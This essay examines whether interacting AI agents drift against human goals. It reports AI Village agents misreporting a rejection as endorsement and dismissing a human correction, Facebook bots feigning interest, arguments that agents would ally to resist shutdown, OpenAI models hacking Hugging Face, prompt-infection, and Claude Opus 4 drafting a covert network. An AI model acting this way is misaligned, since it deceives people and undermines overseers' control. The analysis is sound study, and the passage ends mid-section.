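# Would AI systems that interact with each other come to see humans as unnecessary? The arguments and the multi-agent evidence

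## What would it mean for AI systems to see humans as unnecessary?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now exchange messages with each other as well as with people. A long-standing worry is that they will together conclude that they can do without humans, and act on that conclusion. The phrase "see humans as unnecessary" can refer to what AI systems say about people, whether they leave people out of decisions, or whether they work against people. Good evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

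### The systems in question

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text, and then train further to behave as an assistant. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. By itself, a language model only writes replies. Developers make it into an AI agent by giving it a task and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and letting it take many steps on its own.

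Many copies of one model can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Two instances of Claude share a training history but have separate memories, and information passes between them only if somebody builds a channel for it. Agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. The agents may be instances of a single model or come from competing companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the dangers of such systems as a subject of their own.

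Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A developer can test a single agent's alignment and find nothing wrong. The worry here is that the agent's alignment may change later, when it interacts with other AI systems.

### What an agent carries from one exchange to the next

For agents to change each other's outlook lastingly through conversation, something must last beyond the conversation. The text in a model's context window mostly does not. The context window is the limited stretch of text a model works with at a time, and it holds the agent's instructions, recent messages and the results its tools have returned. Whatever another agent writes enters this window and affects the next reply. Once the session closes, that text has no further effect unless a person or program saves it.

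Many agents do save notes. One example is the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest. It began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day, with a group chat, email and a computer each. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes their routine in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, each agent receives its own memory file and a prompt that covers who it is, its tools, the current goal and what the others have recently said. It then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions it chooses what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a summary and continues from that.

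Agents' notes can both preserve a claim and change it, because a summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts. During a project on global poverty, the Village agents built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and pitched it to Heifer International, a nonprofit, which sent back a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective users that Heifer's teams relied on it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. This is an example of drift, an unintended change in what agents say or pursue that builds up over many exchanges. Notes could in principle preserve and distort a disparaging remark about humans in the same way.

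Conversation alone does not change a model's weights, the numbers inside it that training has set. If a model argues with other agents for a week, a new instance with an empty memory file still starts with no trace of the argument. The weights change only when developers train the model again, which could include training it on transcripts of agents talking. A group of agents can therefore build up an odd local outlook in its notes, and wiping the notes should remove most of it. If the same outlook turned up in every fresh instance of a model, the likely cause would be its training or a prompt that all the instances share.

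### Three meanings and their tests

A stated view is what an agent says about humans, regardless of what it then does. The plainest example would be an agent telling other agents, unprompted, that people only slow the work down. Posts like this drew attention to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in early 2026. A milder case comes from the AI Village, where agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. A Village history by an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later recorded that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". That sentence is about human authority rather than whether humans are needed, but it is still a stated view about humans, one that appears in the agents' own records without any person having requested it.

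A stated view counts as evidence only if the text comes from a model, the prompt does not steer the model towards that view, and the view recurs when someone runs the same set-up again. Role-play does not count, because a language model can write a robot's speech against humanity on request, and the speech shows only that the model followed the request. The same applies to an answer to a prompt that asks for a bold opinion on human obsolescence. Text written by a human posing as an agent does not count either, and ruling this out requires account records or server logs, because writing style will not establish who wrote the text.

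An agent bypasses humans when it acts without consulting or informing people it should have asked, with or without ill will. The evidence is in the agent's actions, so an investigator would want a log showing that it was told to ask, had a working way to ask, and went ahead anyway. It doesn't count as bypassing if nobody told the agent to ask or if its user had approved the whole job in advance. It also doesn't count if the approval step was part of a game, the prompt told the agent to skip that step, or a person was secretly operating the agent's account.

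Kozobarich reports a borderline case. The Village agents were building a role-playing game under a rule that made some of them saboteurs and let the rest vote out a suspect. One agent, Claude Code, had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day a human administrator told them that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one later noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The stakes were trivial, and the agents did hear the administrator out, but a person had supplied the fact that should have settled the matter and it didn't change the outcome. The agents needn't have had any opinion about humans to act this way, since a muddled memory file would produce the same result.

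Opposing humans means acting with the aim of removing people from control or harming them. For example, a team of agents might read in a shared inbox that the operators will switch one of them off that evening, and change the operators' passwords to prevent it. Kozobarich describes nothing like this in the Village. Opposition is also the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence has to show an aim as well as an act. An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, can help, but it may be an incomplete record of why the agent acted. A better method is to keep the task the same, change only whether the act reduces human control, and see if the agent still does it. The aim becomes plausible if the agents reset the passwords only when doing so locks people out, but not if they reset them every Friday as routine maintenance.

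Sabotage on instruction is not evidence of opposition either. In the Village game, each agent rolled a virtual die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code unnoticed. One tried to add an omelette, some gave themselves away in the chat, and others could barely play the saboteur. They did this because the rules required it, but the edits would look much worse to someone who read a log of them without knowing the rules.

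The three can occur in any combination. An agent might write a manifesto against humanity and still ask permission for every step it takes. Another might never mention people but skip a required approval because its last summary left out the rule. We therefore cannot estimate how often agents bypass people by counting hostile posts.

### Skynet and the Facebook bots

The popular picture of machines turning on their makers owes much to fiction. In the *Terminator* films, the AI network Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to destroy the human race to preserve itself, according to a plot summary by the fact-checking site Snopes. In the summer of 2017, the press linked that story to a real experiment at Facebook in which two machines talked to each other.

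In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to haggle. Two agents saw the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and had to divide them. Each agent had its own hidden values for the objects, adding up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise against another network and rewarded it for the points it won.

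The odd language came from that reward, which in some early runs counted points and gave nothing for good English. When the researchers updated both networks during practice, the pair diverged from human language into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in remarks that Snopes reprints that repetition could work as a number, so that "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. To fix the problem, the researchers kept one network fixed as an imitation of a human negotiator and gave the other a round of training on the human dialogues after every four rounds of practice. Facebook mentioned briefly in its own post about the research that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

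BOOM, an Indian news site, traced how the press covered this. The technology site Co.Design ran an article on 14 July that quoted the researchers and the bots. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. By the end of the month outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut its AI down, and the International Business Times asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (McKay, 2017) quotes a headline in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI".

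Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that there was no panic and that the project had continued. His team had stopped particular runs because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The press invented the researchers' fear, but it was right that they had stopped something and that the bots' exchanges were hard for people to follow.

None of the three meanings fits this case. The published snippets are about balls and don't mention humans. The bots had no approval to seek. They did learn to feign interest in a worthless item and concede it later, which the paper calls deceit, and they also tried this on human partners. But they were trained to win points, which explains the behavior without any aim against people. The bots did drift, and the drift was stored in their weights because the practice conversations were themselves the training. Agents that only chat in the AI Village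 do not change in this way.

In the same paper, Lewis and colleagues told their human testers that they were negotiating with other humans, and few testers appeared to realise they were talking to a bot. If people could not pick out a bot in a short exchange about hats in 2017, a reader of the transcripts that have circulated since has little chance of telling from the text alone whether an "agent" is a person.

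In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, called such private codes a "very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about". That was a fair assessment of networks that could only trade hats, but it is much less reassuring about agents that can send email and run code.

### Agents in teams and in large numbers

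Such agents now routinely work together. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They ran for more than 800 hours combined, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings through a common forum. An agent in that arrangement mostly reads what other agents have written.

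The number of agents has also grown. By Anthropic's own count, its main internal platform had about 30,000 agents busy with research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Failures have also affected outside organisations. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

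No staff could read everything that 30,000 agents write, so software does most of the monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, and another system reviews the records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The later review flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them to a person.

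## Why might contact between AI systems pull them away from human goals?

People who worry that contact between AI systems could pull them away from human goals have argued that agents could gain by banding together, that agents learning only from each other could lose what they learned from people, that agents copy their peers, and that the messages that spread best among agents may do people no good. These arguments rest on different mechanisms, and some are reasons to expect change but not hostility.

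### A classification of multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three modes. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that the people responsible for them did not intend and would not want. One example is the German petrol market, where stations began adopting software in 2017 that adjusts prices in response to competitors. Margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. Pricing software can learn to collude without being instructed to, and without any view about motorists, because high prices are profitable.

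They then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty in making commitments that others trust, security weaknesses and emergent agency. Emergent agency means that a group has a capability or goal that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. They suggest that seeking power might be useful to a group of AI agents even where it is useless to each member. In February 2025, they acknowledged that they knew of no such case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. That was before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but the list still only identifies possible mechanisms and gives little indication of how likely they are.

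### Other agents as allies

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the oldest argument, which did not originally depend on contact between AI systems. It claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and nothing in its goal counts against harming people.

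In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the general argument that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent agent won't necessarily care about people.

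With other agents added, the argument runs:

1. An agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best.
2. For almost any goal, it does better with more resources and with nobody able to stop it.
3. People can stop it, and they hold resources it could use.
4. Other agents can help it get resources and keep running.
5. So agents that can reach each other have a reason to combine against human control.

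Only the premise about helpers concerns contact between AI systems, and it gives reasons both for and against expecting contact to pull them away from human goals. Omohundro expects a system to make copies of itself, or proxy agents with its goal, as insurance against its own destruction. Bostrom adds that agents able to change their goals openly could do so to enforce deals with each other. But an agent that wants resources also has reason to take them from other AI systems, and Bostrom concedes that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. If an agent cares only that somebody pursues its goal, having a thousand copies may even weaken its motive to resist shutdown, since it loses little when an operator stops one. Omohundro argues that each copy will usually still try to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment than of the others'.

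An AI's reasons to fight humans also depend on what it could gain by cooperating with them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of winning, has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. As an illustration, suppose an agent values total victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 0.3. If it has a 20 percent chance of winning alone, it does better to cooperate. Now suppose three allies raise the chance to 80 percent. If the four want different things and would split the winnings equally, each expects only 0.2 from fighting, so cooperating with people is still better. If all four have the same goal, each gets the full value of a victory, so each expects 0.8 and does better to fight. The argument that allies make conflict more attractive therefore applies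 most strongly to agents that share a goal people do not, which is why cooperation between copies of one model gets so much attention.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would serve many of his goals but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. For catastrophe to follow, an agent must want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. For example, an assistant that aims both to finish a report and to leave its user in charge has no overall reason to resist being switched off halfway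 through.

Thorstad also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by telling it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do as an agent with tools and a deadline. But Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do doesn't depend on the test.

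Formal work supports a weaker form of the thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but would not make it more likely than not to act for its own survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a somewhat more favourable conclusion. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, whose goals he draws at random so as to favour no outcome in advance, and asks whether it will tend to choose power. He finds some truth in the idea, but often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants, and in those cases the thesis yields no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

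Contact could matter most in that exception, since a large group might have a chance at power that no member has alone. But contact would only give agents a means of seeking power. The availability of allies doesn't by itself give an agent that already values human control a reason to abandon it.

### Learning only from each other

According to the closed-loop argument, the agents themselves change. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of agents cannot keep learning from its own experience, stay completely cut off from human input and remain as safe as it began, all at once. They assume that human standards enter a model through human data and feedback, and that agents retrained only on their own output receive no more of either. They also assume that each round of retraining misses some safe behaviours, which nothing then restores. They conclude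 that the agents drift away from human standards.

In the paper, π* is the ideal probability distribution over all texts a model could produce, which gives how often each text should appear by human standards of safety and accuracy. Nobody can write π* down, so it serves only as a standard for comparison. Nearly all of its probability lies in a set S of safe texts: π*(S) ≥ 1 − ε for some small ε. The agents' own distribution in round t is P_t, and P_t(S) is the share of their output that is safe.

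In each round, the agents pool their output, perhaps filter it by a rule of their own, and draw N texts from the result. Each agent then trains only on those texts, adjusting its weights to make them as probable as possible. Under the isolation condition, the agents' next state depends on π* only through their present state, so they receive no new human text, ratings or corrections.

The paper first applies the data processing inequality, a standard result which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If Θ_t stands for all the agents' weights in round t, then

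I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t),

where I measures how much the weights reveal about the human standard. The paper concludes that this information inevitably decays. The inequality is weaker than that, because it allows the information to stay constant forever. Any actual decline has to come from the sampling.

If a group A of safe behaviours has probability P_t(A), the chance that none of the N samples contains it is

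(1 − P_t(A))^N.

Suppose a model asks for human approval in one reply out of 100, and the agents train on 100 samples. The chance that no sample contains the behaviour is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and a model retrained only on those samples may lose it. If each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training samples, the chance that the behaviour is gone after two rounds is about 0.53. The behaviour can also become more common by chance, and its average share over many such experiments stays at 1 percent, but once it reaches zero it cannot come back. With 1,000 samples a round, the chance of losing it in the first round falls to about 1 in 23,000.

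To measure how far the agents have moved, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)],

summed over all texts z. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the agents seldom produce texts that the human standard calls for. Wang and colleagues show that it can grow in two ways. Probability may leak out of the safe set: if the human standard puts 99 percent of its weight on safe texts and the agents' safe share falls from 99 to 90 and then to 50 percent, the divergence must reach at least 0.07 and then 0.64. Or the agents may stay within the safe set but collapse onto a small part of it. A group that answered every question with the same polite sentence would score badly and harm nobody, so a rising divergence is not by itself a sign of danger.

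The theorem also assumes that a behaviour fades when neither it nor anything in its "neighbourhood" appears in the samples, but it does not define how wide a neighbourhood is. For a neural network, that width could determine whether a behaviour survives. After a round with no questions about poisons, the network may still refuse to explain them because it generalises from samples of refusals to explain explosives.

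The most damaging objection is that sampling does not favour bad behaviour. If an unprompted hostile remark about humans turns up once in 1,000 replies, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 replies will contain none. In a population that starts out mostly friendly, hostile remarks should vanish sooner than requests for approval. Sampling should change and narrow the agents' behaviour, but any turn against people would have to come from something else, such as the rule the agents use to filter their samples.

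The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that only converse, because conversation doesn't change their weights. It assumes an isolated system, so it doesn't cover cases where a developer mixes human text into the training or has people check the samples. Wang and colleagues propose similar remedies, all of which break this isolation: outside verifiers, regular comparison with the original model, rollback to a safe version and added real-world data.

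The researchers tested closed systems directly by running agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds. In one version, a questioner agent and a solver agent trained each other by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to earn reward. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests and asked them 817 questions that test truthfulness. In the reinforcement-learning version, the average harmfulness of replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. In the memory version, the agents' resistance to attack declined more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster.

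These results are relevant but give the theorem only weak support. The memory version suggests that stored notes can do damage even without retraining. However, reinforcement learning does not update a model by copying samples, which is the process the theorem describes. The starting score of 3.6 means that the attacks already worked rather well. Both systems were closed, so without a matching run on fresh human data, the decline cannot be attributed to isolation. The tests also measured compliance with a human attacker and the accuracy of answers, not attitudes toward humans.

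The paper's examples from Moltbook support the theorem even less. The paper presents the site as a closed ecosystem, but it attributes one call for AIs to "go on strike" to a user, and posting on the site does not retrain anybody's model. Its examples are single threads, and it does not measure the same agents before and after. In one thread, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others gave it sound advice to stop using the key and replace it. The paper classifies this exchange as collusion. In the strike thread, a bot posted the same compliment about "insightful architecture" several times. In the most alarming thread, "Destruction of Human Civilization", replies added detail to the plan. That thread shows that some agents went along with a violent premise, but it can't show that long isolation taught them to.

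The paper's appeal to thermodynamics doesn't support its case either. It describes safety as a low-entropy state that decays as entropy, or disorder, rises. But when agents collapse into repetition, the entropy of their output falls, and one of the proposed remedies is to raise it.

### Taking the majority's word

Conformity can pull an agent away from human goals within a single conversation. An agent often can't check everything for itself, so it treats agreement among its peers as evidence of what is true or acceptable. In a multi-agent system, most of what it reads comes from those peers. If they skip human approval, it may infer that this is normal and do the same.

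It is reasonable for an agent to defer to its peers to some extent, but it can go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose an agent judges that it must ask a person first, and such judgements are right 80 percent of the time. Three peers tell it that asking is unnecessary. If the agent had no leaning beforehand and treats each peer as an independent judge who is right 70 percent of the time, it should conclude with 76 percent confidence that the peers are right. But if all three are instances of one model repeating one mistake, they should count as a single judge, and the agent should be 63 percent confident that it must ask.

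There is good evidence that language models conform to their peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this conformity and described agents that abandoned correct judgements for the majority's view. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that the degree of conformity depends on who the peers are as well as on what they say. In fact-checking experiments, *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that conformity improved accuracy under reliable conditions and produced confident errors when the early majority was wrong. It also found that the effect depended on how the agents were connected. With one agent at the centre, the outcome depended heavily on that agent's competence, while dense connections among equals sped up agreement and could let errors cascade.

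Most of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. The argument depends on agents giving way on their operators' rules, and an agent that gives way on a fact might still follow those rules. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests comparing how often an agent criticises other agents' work when alone and when in a group, which would come closer to testing this. The paper also warns that such biases may shift once agents face real stakes and competing goals.

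Conformity can move agents toward human goals or away from them. If most agents in a group ask humans for approval, conformity would lead a careless agent to do the same. It can spread disregard for people only after something else has made that disregard common or led an agent the others trust to express it.

### What gets copied

Selection could start to pull AI systems away from human goals even if no agent wants that outcome. Agents' messages and habits vary, and some get copied more than others. If agents copy habits based on how fast they get a task done, for example, rather than whether they serve people, the habits that become common may not be good for people.

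The clearest demonstrations use hostile messages designed to spread between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction makes each agent that reads it pass it on. In another study they cite, Gu and colleagues showed that a single doctored image could spread a harmful instruction through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. However, people designed these messages to spread, so the studies fall short of showing that harmful habits would arise and prevail on their own.

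The same report mentions a case closer to this worry, an online forum where bots meant to improve the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human participants. Agents may come to deal more with each other than with people because other agents are available, quick and cheap. If a person takes an hour to approve a step and another agent takes a second, a team judged on speed will tend to keep habits that avoid the person. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with a human in the loop, which would also put pressure on the companies deploying them.

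But people do much of the selecting. Developers choose which models to train further, and customers can drop an agent that ignores them. The agents' starting dispositions matter too. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, populations of older models played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 percent. The same kind of selection led to different levels of cooperation, so the result can't be predicted from selection pressure alone. And the agents were cooperating with each other, which can be bad for everyone else, as the example of the German petrol stations shows.

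### What each argument predicts

If agents are reasoning instrumentally, we should expect them to act to keep themselves running or gain resources more often when they have allies, and most often when the allies share their goal and success looks likely. We should also expect them to stop when this no longer helps with the goal. They could do all this without hostile talk, and a capable agent planning to escape control would have reason to avoid it. Only this one of the four arguments directly predicts opposition to humans.

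Closed-loop learning should change a model's weights, so its effects should appear even in new instances with empty memories and grow with each round of retraining. Rare behaviours should disappear first, whether harmful or helpful. Larger samples or added human data should slow the loss. A sudden change in agents that nobody has retrained would point to another cause.

If conformity is what pulls agents away from human goals, an agent should behave like its group, and the effect should fade when it works alone with a clean memory. A useful test would move one agent between a group that asks for approval and a group that doesn't. If the agent picks up carelessness from the second group but not caution from the first, something besides conformity is involved.

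If selection is at work, changing what gets rewarded should change which habits spread. When a team is rewarded only for speed, approval requests should become rarer over successive generations of agents or shared notes. The agents would then probably bypass humans, perhaps without ever saying anything about them. Penalising missing approvals should bring the requests back.

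## What do language models talk about when left alone together?

Developers and outside researchers have connected pairs of language models, told them little or nothing about what to discuss, and recorded the conversations. If contact alone could turn AI systems against people, it might well show up in these conversations, since no user or task directs them. Most of the pairs produced philosophy, mutual praise, emoji and a lot of repetition.

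### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic connected two instances and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of these interactions, the two soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and later wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of blank space.

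Anthropic counted the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named the end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. Some later accounts exaggerate how common the state was. The post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* says it occurred in about 100 percent of open-ended conversations, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 percent is for conversations that turned to consciousness. Anthropic says only that "most" turned to spiritual themes.

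The set-up also partly explains the strangest material, because two models that couldn't end the conversation had to keep writing after they had run out of things to say. When Anthropic let the models end it, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

Opus 4 also entered the bliss state during automated safety tests that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. It did so within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the harmful tasks. In the example Anthropic published, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began by laying out a secret network with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency mixing and kill switches tied to a heartbeat. Midway through, it said that the system had meant to "grow us to the point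 where control becomes unnecessary", and by the end it was writing verses about a gateless gate.

That line about control is the closest these transcripts come to the idea that humans are unnecessary, but it fails the test for a stated view. It is about control rather than whether humans are needed, and it came up in a scenario that an auditor was pushing towards danger. The drift into verse is not reassuring either, because Opus 4 had already gone along with the scheme by then.

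### Later Claude models

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in half of its conversations. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance, and Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience.

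The way the conversations ended also changed. Between instances of Claude Opus 4.1, 32 percent of conversations ended in the bliss state, which Anthropic found had disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended up trading single emoji. In 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't end the conversation.

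*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) disputes part of this. In the study, six models talked to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four reached the bliss state, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which should not have according to Anthropic's account. Different prompts or different definitions of the state could explain the disagreement. It is safer to say that the state has become rarer in newer Claude models than to say that it has disappeared.

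Anthropic also noticed that the models lacked direction without an outside goal. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question, but dropped it within a few turns and then either tried to say goodbye or repeated themselves. This counts against the idea that free conversation gives models a shared purpose, hostile or otherwise. It is weaker evidence about agents at work, because their users give them a goal.

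Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, has no section on self-conversations, so it contains no comparable figures for those models.

### Models from other developers

Other companies' models settle into different topics. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) gave pairs of instances an opening such as "talk about anything" and let them run for 30 turns. Two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted and redrafted a "Growth Contract" for somebody's career, and each asked the other for personal details that neither had. Some conversations between instances of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into pornography, which one author called unusual and mostly specific to Grok.

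A reader of the same post tried the set-up with GPT-4o and found the result boring. The two instances produced an ever longer plan for consulting "stakeholders" about AI in schools. It advised schools to address worries that AI might replace teachers by emphasising its role as a support tool. This is corporate boilerplate and reveals little about any underlying attitude, but two AI systems, left to themselves, did recommend that people keep their jobs.

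In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing seven models with copies of themselves and with each other. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected how a model talks more than what it was talking about. When copies of a model debated each other, their replies started near those of other models and then moved, turn by turn, into a separate region. This happened even when the researchers assigned no sides, and a selection of repeated runs ended up in comparable regions.

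Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which is less convincing than the repeated runs. For two models A and B, the score divides the average squared distance between their final replies by the spread W(A) of A's own replies. That average always equals

W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centres)².

The score therefore can't fall below one, and two equally spread clusters lying exactly on top of each other would score two. The researchers treat any value above one as a sign of separation. All their models pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08, but they would have passed even if their clusters weren't separated.

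When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and pulled its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, which Anthropic also found when Haiku talked with itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The outcome therefore depends on which models are talking, and a finding about two Claudes may not apply to a mixed team.

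Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether such conversations make a model more dangerous. They gave models harmful requests with a finished self-conversation still in the context window. The models responded safely more often than they did without the conversation, and their responses were safest in the bliss state. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that safety declined, though their agents changed over many rounds rather than in one conversation. The improvement may also be partly an artefact, because a model that responds to a question about nerve gas with spiritual language about oneness would probably count as safe.

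### How a slight tendency could grow

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. One instance makes a warm remark about the mystery of existence. The other, with that remark in its context window, adopts the same tone and replies a little more warmly, and the first then does the same. A person in place of either instance would soon break the loop by changing the subject.

Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares Claude's conversations with itself to an image generator repeatedly redrawing its own output. A slight bias in how the generator draws people can grow into a monstrous caricature. On his account, Claude has a slight bias towards a "hippie" character, and 30 turns of self-conversation amplify it.

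If a tendency has strength s₀ at the start and each turn multiplies it by 1 + r, its strength after n turns is

sₙ = s₀(1 + r)ⁿ.

A theme that grows by 5 percent a turn is only 1.4 times as strong after seven turns and about 4.3 times as strong after 30. This fits Anthropic's finding that models allowed to stop early never reached bliss. But 5 percent might not be enough, because a theme that took up 2 percent of the first message would take up less than 9 percent of the thirtieth. To fill the whole message by then, it would have to grow by about 14 percent a turn.

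The rate r can also be negative, in which case hostility shrinks with each reply. If each model answered a contemptuous remark about people with 5 percent less contempt, only about a fifth would remain after 30 turns. Models could talk each other into dismissing humans in this way only if they already had some tendency to do so and their replies strengthened it.

Ko and Geiping's results fit this account, since their models start close together and separate gradually. But a co-author of the attractor-states post suggests another cause of gradual drift. A long, odd conversation may be so unlike a model's training examples that the model loses its assistant habits and behaves roughly like the base model, the network before developers trained it to be an assistant. In Olmo, a family of open models, versions from early in assistant training repeated themselves heavily, much as the base model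 does, and grew more coherent as training went on. The co-author allows that something more interesting may be happening.

Models might drift in long conversations because they amplify each other's tendencies or because their assistant habits wear off. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by replacing one model with bland scripted replies and keeping the conversation just as long. The drift should stop growing if it comes from amplification, since the scripted replies wouldn't reinforce it, but should continue if the habits wear off with length.

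The bliss state may not require a second AI. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which a single model, prompted to keep attending to its own processing, produced structured reports of subjective experience. The paper draws a close parallel between these reports and the bliss state. Amplification could still contribute, because a lone model also reads what it has just written, but contact between AI systems would then not be the cause.

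### Where the tendency comes from

A feedback loop amplifies something already present, and the main candidates are the character that developers train into a model, a general tendency to agree, and themes in its training text.

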